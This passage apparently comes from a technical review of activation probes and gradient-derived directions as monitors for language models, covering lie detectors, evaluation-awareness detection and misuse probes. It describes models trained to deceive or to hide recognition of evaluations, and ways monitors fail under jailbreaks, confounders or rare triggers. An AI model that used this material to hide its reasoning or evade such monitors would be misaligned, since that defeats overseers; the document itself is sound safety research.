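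The best single probe raised the average AUROC across the ten datasets from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best specialised probe for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the dataset they were testing. Even without that inflation, the higher score wouldn't prove that deception lacks a common direction, since each specialised probe may have avoided a different confounder. Training one probe on all the datasets together would test for a common direction more directly.

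The same ambiguity affects a result in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026). A detector separated truthful responses almost perfectly from lies the model was instructed to tell, but barely separated truthful responses from spontaneous lies. The detector may have learned to recognise the instruction, or the model may represent the two kinds of lie differently. An overall score would hide this failure, because spontaneous lies made up only 271 of 2,979 deceptive responses from the smaller model and 122 of 2,928 from the larger one.

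As a control, Cooney and colleagues prompted the original Qwen models, which had not been trained to deceive, to hide a belief about the user's gender. The Goldowsky-Dill probe did little better than guessing on these models too, so its failure can be explained without any change to the model's representations during training. A probe that reads the model's answer to "Did you lie?" had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted models but did much worse on the trained ones, so a change caused by training is the more likely explanation for the drop.

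### What makes probes more robust

Probes can work with few harmful examples, at least when the new data resemble the training data. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for spam and dishonesty on as few as one to ten positive examples. Using all the available negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty) raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 compared with using equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Larger models generally needed fewer positive examples.

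The gains from adding negative examples mostly disappeared under distribution shift. When Tyagi and Heimersheim applied the email-spam probes to text messages, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by only 0.012 and lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-positive rate by 3.1 percentage points. Extra positive examples written by a language model helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to learn the language model's writing style, which had become a confounder.

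The content of the training examples can matter more than their number. In the toy example, suppose half of the training texts in each class have the confounder. The averages are then (2, 1.5) with the concept and (0, 1.5) without it, so the mean difference is (2, 0) and its AUROC is 0.92 in every row of the table. The paired formats for evaluation awareness and von Klinski and colleagues' instructions to answer wrongly both balance a confounder in this way. The method only works for confounders the researcher knows about. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' confounder tests but scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt, so other confounders probably remain.

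More varied training data alone is less reliable. When Cooney and colleagues replaced the standard training data with Natarajan and colleagues' more varied instructions, the median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen 3.6 27B but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for the closely related Qwen 3.5 27B.

Another approach changes the activations the probe reads by first asking the model "Did you lie?" This gave a balanced accuracy of 0.65 on the models trained to deceive, compared with 0.52 for the Goldowsky-Dill probe. Both had a median AUROC of 0.75, so the improvement seems to come from scores that stay closer to the threshold rather than from better ranking. The question can also backfire. The same kind of probe scored only 0.328 on Llama's answers under a shared character prompt, perhaps because a model playing a flat-earther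 would call the true answer a lie.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tested a more general instruction for detecting malicious prompts. After the user's message, they add a 29-token request to classify the input as malicious or benign, and read the activation at the end of the request. They discard the request before the model answers, so it doesn't change the answer. They tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, each time leaving one dataset out of the training data and measuring detection on it.

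| Added text | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| Request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Request to classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Request to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The figures are average changes in AUROC, in hundredths. Asking for a classification helped in 22 of 27 model-dataset combinations. Meaningless labels worked about as well as real ones, so most of the improvement comes from the request itself. But naming the real classes did help at a false-positive rate of 1%.

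On Gemma, the request seems to address the problem of different sources being represented differently. Without it, malicious prompts from different sources lay along different directions, and probes had an AUROC of 0.74 on a source they had not seen. When the request was added, the directions became more alike and the AUROC rose to 0.93. Llama and Qwen already scored 0.93 and 0.96 on this test without the request, so they had little room to improve. David and Fomin say the request improves ranking but not calibration, so an operator would still have to check the threshold on new traffic.

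## How gradient-derived directions fail under distribution shift

Once computed, a gradient-derived direction is a fixed vector, and a monitor scores activations along it just as it would along a mean difference, so a change in the model's derivatives in deployment doesn't itself change the scores. The monitor fails if the vector never pointed along the concept, or if activations in deployment vary along it for reasons other than the concept.

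### Classifier gradients

A classifier's gradient reflects any confounder in the labels, even if the classifier is nonlinear. In the previous section's example, the best possible classifier for the training data depends only on 2x + 3y, where x is the concept's coordinate and y is the confounder's. Its gradient therefore points along (2, 3), like the mean difference, and fails in the same way.

Distribution shift can cause another problem if the monitor uses the classifier's own predictions. A recursive feature machine (RFM) predicts from an activation's similarity to its training activations. With a bandwidth of 1, an activation at a distance of 10 from every training activation has a similarity of about 0.00005 to each, so the prediction will usually be close to 0 whatever the training labels were. If 0 means "harmless", the monitor will usually classify a harmful text as harmless when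 its activation is this far from the training data. A dot product with one of the RFM's directions doesn't shrink toward 0 with distance, although it may still misclassify the text.

To test how well directions transfer within HaluEval, Beaglehole and colleagues learned them from question answering and used them to detect hallucinations in the benchmark's general part. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama-3.1-8B.

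| Method | Accuracy, question answering | Accuracy, general | F1, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM, best layer | 91.6 | 82.0 | 0.669 |
| Linear regression, best layer | 92.0 | 78.6 | 0.617 |
| Logistic regression, best layer | 92.8 | 71.0 | 0.244 |
| LAT (principal component), best layer | 77.3 | 80.1 | 0.629 |
| RFM, layers combined by RFM | 93.8 | 83.7 | 0.720 |
| RFM, layers combined by linear regression | 93.7 | 84.6 | 0.721 |
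| Linear regression, layers combined by linear regression | 92.9 | 84.0 | 0.711 |
| Logistic regression, layers combined by logistic regression | 93.5 | 81.8 | 0.638 |

The single-layer ranking of the RFM and the two regressions reverses on the new data. The RFM outperforms linear regression by 3.4 percentage points, far more than the reported uncertainties of 0.2 to 0.3. But this is weak evidence that gradients in particular make a direction more robust, because LAT also outperforms both regressions, even though it uses no gradients and was by far the worst of these methods on question answering.

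RFM's lead over linear regression nearly disappears when the monitor combines layers. With one direction per layer and a linear final classifier, RFM directions reach 84.6% and linear regression 84.0%, with uncertainties of 0.5 and 0.4. However, these results reflect more than transfer, because Beaglehole and colleagues divided the general texts evenly into validation and test sets of about 2,250 each and trained the final classifier on the validation labels. The combined monitors could therefore use the new data to weight the layers and set the threshold, which an operator with no labelled examples from the new setting couldn't do.

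The single-layer detectors also need a threshold, which Beaglehole and colleagues fitted after finding the directions. They don't say whether they used question-answering or general texts to fit the threshold or to choose the best layer.

The threshold could explain logistic regression's F1 score of 0.244. Accuracy and F1 together determine how many texts a detector correctly flagged. If T is the share of all texts that are correct alarms and E is the share of errors, then

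F1 = 2T / (2T + E)

For logistic regression, E is 0.29, so T is about 0.047. The same calculation gives 0.172 for linear regression and 0.182 for the RFM, so logistic regression found only about a quarter as many hallucinations as either. The hallucinations it found and its errors together make up 34% of the texts, so at most 34% contain hallucinations. At least 21% do, because the RFM combined by an RFM correctly flagged that many. Logistic regression therefore caught between 14% and 22% of the hallucinations. A detector that never flagged a text would be between 66% and 79% accurate, so logistic regression, at 71.0%, may be less accurate than such a detector.

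The paper gives no AUROC, so it is unclear from these figures whether the threshold or the ranking was at fault. If 33% of the texts contain hallucinations, logistic regression's false-positive rate was about 1%, and its AUROC would be about 0.81, assuming Gaussian scores of equal spread. That would mean it ranked the texts reasonably well but its threshold was much too high. If 21% of the texts contain hallucinations, the false-positive rate was 16% and the AUROC, under the same assumption, only about 0.57. Combining layers raised the F1 score to 0.638, but this could have improved both the ranking and the threshold. Logistic regression's untuned default settings may also have contributed to its low score.

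### Derivatives taken at the wrong point

Model gradients don't depend on concept labels in this way, but they do depend on where the researcher computes them. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse is

y = a² + b

and a is about 0.1 on the texts used to find the direction. The gradient there is (0.2, 1), which is almost entirely along b. In deployment, some requests have the activation (3, 0), where the gradient is (6, 1). The old direction gives such a request a score of 0.6 and gives a request at (0, 1) a score of 1. The actual values of y are 9 and 1, so the monitor ranks them the wrong way round.

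A derivative can also be close to zero where the model is most certain. If the probability of refusal is p = 1 / (1 + e^−y), its derivative with respect to y is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at y = 0 but only 0.0003 at y = 8, where the model is almost sure to refuse. In an average gradient of p, a borderline request at y = 0 therefore has about 750 times the weight of a clear one at y = 8. Suppose the gradient of y is (1, 0) for 99 such clear requests and (0, 1) for one borderline request. The second coordinate of the average gradient of p is more than seven times the first, so a single request largely determines the direction.

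Differentiating y instead of p, as researchers do when they use a difference of logits, removes this problem at the output, but it doesn't help with saturation inside the model, such as in an attention weight that is already close to 1.

The model may also rely on different information in a new context. Suppose y is the larger of a and b. Harmful requests in the original data have the activation (2, 1) and harmless ones (−1, −2), so a is always larger and the gradient is always (1, 0). A jailbreak lowers a to −1 but leaves b at 1. The model still refuses because y now depends on b, but the gradient direction gives the request a score of −1, the same as a harmless one. The mean difference, (3, 3), gives it a score of 0, halfway between the usual scores of 9 and −9, which is ambiguous but better than scoring it as harmless.

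Averaging over many contexts doesn't necessarily solve this, because an average Jacobian may not behave like any of the individual Jacobians, as Ostrow and colleagues point out. Suppose the later layers turn a small push 60 degrees to the left in half of all contexts and 60 degrees to the right in the other half, without changing its length. The average Jacobian halves the length of the push and doesn't turn it, which happens in none of the contexts. The earlier Yes/No example, where opposite signs cancel, is the extreme case. Ostrow and colleagues illustrate the mismatch in four open models, using texts that include Wikipedia articles, Python code, mathematics and news.

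A statement such as "today is opposite day" could change how a model handles many features at once, and an attacker could try something similar. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that averaging over generic text preserves only a direction's general effect. An effect that appears only after a rare trigger has almost no weight in the average, even if it is large when the trigger is present.

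### Sensitive directions that start to vary

Testing on familiar data won't reveal the risk of a sensitive direction if activations in that data hardly vary along it. In the first section's toy model, most of the gradient lies along c, which is zero on all ordinary text. Projecting activations onto the gradient therefore separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, and testing more held-out examples of the same kind would give the same result. But detection becomes poor if c begins to vary in deployment for reasons unrelated to harm, as in the earlier calculation.

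The gradient direction in this example fails as a monitor for harm, but it still predicts what the toy model will do, because variation in c makes the model refuse harmless requests and accept harmful ones. The opposite problem occurs when a direction has a large derivative but stays inactive. This helps explain why removing the features with the largest gradients changed few of Gemma's answers in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment.

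In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) found a related problem in image classifiers. They built images with a digit in one half and an uninformative pattern in the other, and varied which half held the digit. The gradients of ordinary networks highlighted the pattern as well as the digit. Their explanation was that information about where digits appear in other images leaks into each image's gradient. Networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes to their inputs had much less of this problem. A language model's gradient on one text could similarly include directions that matter only for other texts.

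### The choice of words and texts

A model-gradient direction depends on the output the researcher differentiates, so it can fail when the same behaviour takes another form. Suppose preparing to refuse in English raises the first activation coordinate by 2, and preparing to refuse in Chinese raises the second by 2. A direction computed from the logit of "Sorry" might be (1, 0), which would give the English refusal a score of 2 and the Chinese refusal a score of 0. The direction could also miss a refusal when an AI agent ends a task without writing one.

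The Jacobian lens has a direction for every token, but someone has to decide which tokens to watch. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses the lens to measure whether Qwen3-8B internally treats a claim as false. It counts how many of the lens's top ten tokens are on a list of 15 English and 35 Chinese words, with the Chinese words taken from the model's reasoning. An English-only list would miss any disbelief expressed in Chinese. The list also includes "confused" and "misunderstanding", which could also appear in the top ten when the model is merely unsure.

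A lens can be applied to texts that differ from those used to build it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) fits a lens to the base version of the 7-billion-parameter model Olmo 3, using 616 generic passages of 128 tokens, and applies it to three further-trained versions without refitting. *REVEAL* (2026) applies lenses to records of AI agents at work, also without refitting them on those records.

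Suppose a lens is built by averaging gradients over a set of texts, of which 95% are ordinary prose and 5% are agent transcripts. If the gradient for some word is (1, 0) in the prose and (0, 1) in the transcripts, the average is (0.95, 0.05). In a deployment that consists only of agent transcripts, this average direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient in those transcripts, (0, 1).

Further training can make gradient-derived directions outdated, a risk that activation-derived directions partly avoid. If training changes only the layers after the one a monitor reads, that layer's activations for any given text stay the same, and so does the difference between mean activations. But the gradients at that layer depend on the later layers, so a gradient-derived direction computed before the training may no longer describe how the model's output responds to changes in those activations.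 The monitor's scores for a given text would stay the same, so they could not be used to detect the problem.

### Testing the Jacobian lens as a detector

In a small test on Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for answers that the model represented internally but suppressed. The J-lens detected such answers for 25 prompts and the logit lens for 21, in layers between 61% and 94% of the model's depth. The J-lens may not be more accurate, since some of its additional detections could be false alarms.

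*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* compares the J-lens directly with probes on data unlike those used to build them. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B to write a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised an evaluation, and to keep that recognition out of its reasoning. They used the sign to label each prompt. They built ten linear probes and 22 lens scores from the original model, which had not been trained to use the sign, and tested how well these predicted the sign from the trained model's activations.

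The scores worked best just before the model began reasoning. The table shows AUROCs at that point for the best lens score, the best probe and the word list that Gurnee and colleagues used to measure evaluation awareness.

| Prompts | Best lens score | Best probe | Gurnee and colleagues' words |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (real conversations) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.676 |
| BBH (reasoning questions) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.542 |
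| EvalAwareBench (harmful requests, some with test-like cues) | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.519 |
| Triggers (agent tasks edited to hint at a test) | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.446 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.531 |

The best lens score has the higher median, but neither method is reliable. The lens's clearest advantage is on EvalAwareBench, where the probe is close to chance. The probe is clearly better on BBH, but a detector could do well there by recognising the format of the question, since the first word of the prompt, "Answer" or "Make", predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. On Triggers, neither method does better than guessing.

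The lens scores depended heavily on which words they used. Gurnee and colleagues' score, based on "fictional" and "simulation", had agreed well with another interpretability tool on Claude transcripts, but its median here is only 0.531. The best lens score uses a longer list, including "benchmark", "graded" and "placeholder", and subtracts a score for words associated with real use, such as "customer" and "production".

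The researchers chose the best lens score, the best probe and the best token position by their results on these same four benchmarks, so both medians are somewhat inflated. The lens had 22 candidates and the probe had ten, so the lens had more chances to score well by luck. To see what luck could produce, the researchers also tested 12 neutral directions, choosing layers as they did for the probes. The 95th percentile of these directions' scores had a median of 0.692, higher than the best probe's 0.661. The lens's 0.717 is slightly higher than both, but the neutral directions did not go through the lens's selection process, so this is not strong evidence that the lens did better than lucky selection would.

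The label is narrower than evaluation awareness. The sign tended to appear on prompts where the original model's output included remarks that a question looked like a test (rank correlation 0.42), but it had a slight negative correlation with remarks that the user intended to evaluate the model (−0.09). A detector that responded to suspicion about the user's motives could therefore score badly on this test even if it worked as intended.

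An activation-derived direction can also steer a behaviour without predicting when it will occur, so the difference between detection and intervention doesn't always match the difference between activations and gradients. One of the probes uses a mean difference computed from 16 pairs of prompts, such as one that describes a conversation with a real user and one that describes a conversation with an AI evaluator. Its median AUROC was only 0.485, as reported in the previous section. Yet adding this direction at six layers raised the share of answers with the sign from 5% to 41% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Steering in the opposite direction lowered the share on WildChat from 15% to 1%.

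The study doesn't test the gradient of a single chosen output, such as a refusal logit. Drechsel and Herbold compared gradients of that kind with mean differences, but they mostly scored gradients against gradients, and none of their tasks involved deception or harm. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* describes a much broader test, in which the research group applied its lie-detection probes to 28 deception datasets. Each of the five linear probes ranked deceptive examples below honest ones on at least one unfamiliar dataset. The retrospective reports no gradient-derived detector, so it is unclear whether an average output gradient would have avoided those reversals or had others.

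## Building and checking a monitor that uses both

An activation-derived direction can include a confounder that the model ignores, and a model-gradient direction can point along an axis where activations never vary. A monitor can reduce both risks by computing its score from activation statistics and using gradients to decide which parts of the direction to keep.

### Gradients as a veto

In the first section's toy model, the mean difference between harmful and harmless requests is (2, 2, 0) and the gradient of refusal is (1, 0, 5). Multiplying them coordinate by coordinate gives (2, 0, 0). The second entry is zero because the model doesn't respond to b, and the third is zero because c doesn't vary on ordinary text. Keeping only the coordinates of the mean difference where the product isn't zero gives the direction (2, 0, 0). This direction gives a score of 2 to both the harmful request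 in the new language, which the full mean difference scored at −4, and the jailbreak, which the gradient scored at −4.

Single coordinates of a real activation need not mean anything, so a researcher would first split the mean difference into more meaningful parts, such as SAE features or principal components. For a part along a direction v of length 1, a rough measure of its importance is

(difference between the class averages along v) × √(average of (g·v)²)

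where g is the gradient of the model's output on one prompt. The squares prevent cancellation. In the earlier Yes/No example, the average gradient is (0, 0), so a veto based on it would discard the one coordinate that decides every answer.

The overlap between the probe's and the gradient's feature lists in Tiwari and colleagues' experiment was a cruder version of this selection. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report in *Circuits Updates*, a series of preliminary notes from Anthropic, that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model. Both results are about changing behaviour, so they don't show that a veto improves detection in new settings.

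A veto can also remove a feature the monitor needs. In the earlier example where refusal depends on the larger of a and b, the gradient on the original data is (1, 0), so the veto removes b. The jailbreak that lowers a then scores the same as a harmless request, whereas the full mean difference gave it an ambiguous score. The choice of which output to differentiate also matters. In Jayabahu's game, the gradient of the model's answer would favour features for the expected answer over features for the truth, so it would be the wrong gradient to use for a lie detector.

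A researcher who also corrects for noise should apply the veto first. In the two-coordinate example from the section on activation statistics, the second coordinate only helps to cancel noise. The mean difference is (2, 0), so the veto gives that coordinate no weight. Multiplying by the inverse covariance afterwards restores the useful weights (1, −0.8). This correction also adds a risk, because a confounder that raises the second coordinate by 3 lowers the score by 2.4, more than the 2 that the concept adds.

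Gradients could also help choose the layer. Drechsel and Herbold found that using the best single layer for a mean difference beat using all layers in 88% of detection comparisons, but in only 32% of intervention comparisons. They chose these single layers by detection score, so they didn't test whether gradients would pick better ones. A cautious approach is to shortlist the layers that detect the concept about equally well on held-out settings, and use the gradient only to choose among those.

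### A hybrid of activations and gradients

Drechsel and Herbold also built HYBRIEND, an encoder–decoder that learns from both signals. Its encoder computes the detection score from activations, and its decoder predicts the difference between two parameter gradients, which specifies how to change the model's weights.

They tested it on eight tasks. The table averages the results for Pythia-70M, GPT-2, Qwen-3.5-2B and Gemma-2-2B, with detection in per cent and intervention in percentage points.

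| Method | Detection | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 93 | 4 |
| Average parameter gradient | 86 | 13 |
| Encoder–decoder, activations only | 71 | 6 |
| Encoder–decoder, parameter gradients only | 78 | 9 |
| Hybrid | 85 | 12 |

The hybrid does better than both encoder–decoders that use a single signal. Compared with the simple averages, it detects less well than the mean difference and does slightly worse than the average parameter gradient on both measures.

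Detection scores varied widely between tasks. On emotion, the hybrid beat the mean difference in all four models, averaging 93% against 79%. On the language of a text it averaged 62% against 97%, and on gender in Gemma-2-2B it scored 15.5% against 100%. The hybrid may score lower overall partly because its encoder reads all layers at once. Using all layers instead of the best one lowered the mean difference's score by 9.5 points on average, which is about the size of the overall gap between the two methods.

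Operators also have little reason to use one learned feature for both detection and intervention. They can store a mean difference for detection and a gradient for intervention, and each keeps its score from the table.

Hsu and colleagues divide the work differently. They use backpropagation to learn only the steering strength and leave the probe's direction unchanged. Training the probe requires one label per prompt, while learning the strength requires complete example answers, which take more work to write.

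### Running costs

Once a researcher has computed a direction, applying it takes one dot product per token, whether it came from activations or gradients. For an activation with 4,096 coordinates, this takes about 8,000 arithmetic operations. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion operations to process the same token, roughly two million times as many. A veto adds no computation at this stage, because the remaining parts add up to a single vector.

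On GPT-2 medium, a monitor that needs a new gradient for every input would more than double the processing time, because a backward pass took about as much arithmetic as a forward pass and 1.3 times as long. The server would also have to store intermediate values that it normally discards.

The amount of computation the Jacobian lens needs depends on how many words the monitor watches. The next table shows the added arithmetic per token for GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

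| What the monitor reads | Added arithmetic |
|---|---|
| 100 words at five layers | 0.2% |
| 1,000 words at five layers | 1.7% |
| Whole vocabulary at one layer | 17% |
| Whole vocabulary at five layers | 87% |
| Whole vocabulary at all 24 layers | 417% |

The short lists add little computation because the operator can compute each word's direction in advance. The percentage increase in running time is somewhat larger, at least about 1.2% in the same tests, because starting an extra calculation takes time however small it is. Reading the whole vocabulary adds proportionally less computation in larger models, but reading it at 24 layers would still add more than 40% for a model with 80 layers, 8,192 coordinates and 128,000 tokens.

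If the monitor converts scores for a short list of watched words to probabilities over that list alone, the probabilities must add up to 1 even when the user asks about the weather. An alarming word can then get a high probability even though none of the listed words is active. The monitor should instead apply its threshold to the scores themselves, or compare them with scores for unrelated words, as Gurnee and colleagues did for evaluation awareness.

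Building the lens takes additional time. On one small data-centre GPU, fitting it to GPT-2 medium took about 40 minutes with 100 texts and would take six to seven hours with 1,000. The operator has to refit it only when the model changes.

The lens can be improved without making it slower to run. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a "J++ lens" that sorts activations into clusters and fits a Jacobian to each. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard clusters that give poor results. This still produces one matrix per layer, so each word has one direction. In their preliminary tests, the new lens found intermediate concepts more reliably than the original.

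The main alternative to a probe is a language model that reads the text, which Kramár and colleagues estimate costs more than 10,000 times as much for their cyberattack monitor. To reduce the cost of using both, they set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, raises an alarm for those above the upper one, and sends only those in between to the language model. One such combination had a lower measured error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

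### Checks before deployment

Researchers should first hold out whole settings, such as a product, a language or a type of attack, because a random split of one dataset leaves the same confounders in both the training and test data. Kramár and colleagues used ordinary traffic from one Google service for training and from another for validation and testing. They validated on prompts unrelated to coding, tested on coding prompts, and kept long prompts and known jailbreaks out of both training and validation. A thousand examples from one new setting show how well a monitor works there, but they are only one test of whether it transfers. The result for the worst setting matters as much as the average.

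The next comparison is with monitors that use only the text. A simple one might use the text's length, first word or format. If it does as well as the activation monitor, the test gives no evidence that the activation monitor detects anything beyond these surface features. A language model is a stronger baseline. On Kramár and colleagues' weighted measure, Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 2.0%, their selected probe 2.6% and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 3.7%. The probe missed fewer known jailbreaks than Flash (2.4% against 8.7%) but twice as many attacks disguised as stories (42% against 21%). A probe that makes more errors than a language model may still be worth using because it takes little compute.

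This comparison needs to be repeated for each new model. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A text-only monitor that was accurate on older models could therefore be less effective on newer ones.

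The third check separates the concept from each known confounder. For format, the researcher needs harmful and harmless texts in both formats. The most revealing comparison is between harmful texts without the confounder and harmless texts with it. In the earlier example with a mean difference of (2, 3), this comparison gave an AUROC of only 0.16. If the monitor fails this check, the researcher should balance the training data and start again before looking at causes.

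Then the researcher removes the direction from the activations and measures the model's behaviour. As controls, the researcher also removes random directions that take away as much of the activation, and checks that the model still writes normally. If the monitor uses a gradient veto, the researcher should remove the rejected part separately. If this affects the behaviour as much as removing the part the monitor kept, or more, the veto was wrong. A monitor can still be useful when removing its direction doesn't change the behaviour, for the reasons given earlier, but that result is a reason to retest the monitor after every round of further training.

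The threshold should be set last, because changing the direction or how the monitor combines token scores would require a new one. It should be based on data that resemble the traffic the monitor will see, including conversations of similar length. Small samples can't establish a very low false-positive rate. If 1,000 harmless conversations cause no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, since a monitor with that rate would produce no false alarms in about 5% of such tests. Supporting a claim of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms.

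Operators can often estimate a monitor's false-positive rate from unlabelled traffic. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful and the operator sets the threshold so that 0.1% of all conversations trigger an alarm, harmful conversations can account for at most a tenth of the alarms. The false-positive rate is then between 0.09% and 0.1%. Operators still need labelled harmful examples to measure how many the monitor misses.

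### False alarms among a million conversations

Suppose 100 of a million conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of them at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It correctly flags 90 conversations and wrongly flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are correct.

If a distribution shift raises the false-positive rate to 1% and the monitor still catches 90% of the harmful conversations, it produces about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of all alarms are correct. At five minutes per alarm, human review time rises from about 91 hours to 841. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%, or one false alarm per 11,000 harmless conversations.

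A second monitor can filter out false alarms. Suppose a language model reviews every alarm, confirms 90% of the correct ones and dismisses 95% of the false ones. The next table shows the alarms that remain.

| False-positive rate of first monitor | Correct alarms left | False alarms left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 81 | 50 | 62% |
| 1% | 81 | 500 | 14% |

This assumes that the second monitor is as accurate on the first one's mistakes as on other conversations. It may be less accurate, because two monitors can wrongly flag the same harmless conversations. In Kramár and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of harmless cybersecurity questions, and such questions probably cause many of a cyberattack probe's false alarms. If the second monitor dismissed only 86% of the false alarms, the share of correct alarms in the first row would fall from 62% to 37%.

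### What developers report using

The UK government's AI Security Institute wrote in its December 2026 *Technical primer* that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques were "poorly understood". Developers still use activation monitors alongside other defences.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes against cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed this deployment. They trained their probes on labelled activations and applied them to users' prompts, not the model's answers. They found no way to substantially reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which an attacker keeps changing a prompt in response to the defence.

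Anthropic also runs interpretability-based monitors in production, according to Lindsey's update of December 3, 2026. These monitors build on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Gurnee and colleagues present the Jacobian lens mainly as a tool for investigation, where a person can follow up on a suspicious word before drawing a conclusion.

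Another Anthropic monitor runs a text-based check with little extra computation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) have Claude assess each conversation immediately after it answers. The model has already processed the conversation and can reuse the stored results, so the assessment needs only a short instruction and a few more tokens. On Claude Fable 5, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These figures measure agreement with that classifier, which can itself be wrong. Anthropic has used the method since June 2026 as one layer among several, and has found large-scale misuse with it that the company's other methods had missed.
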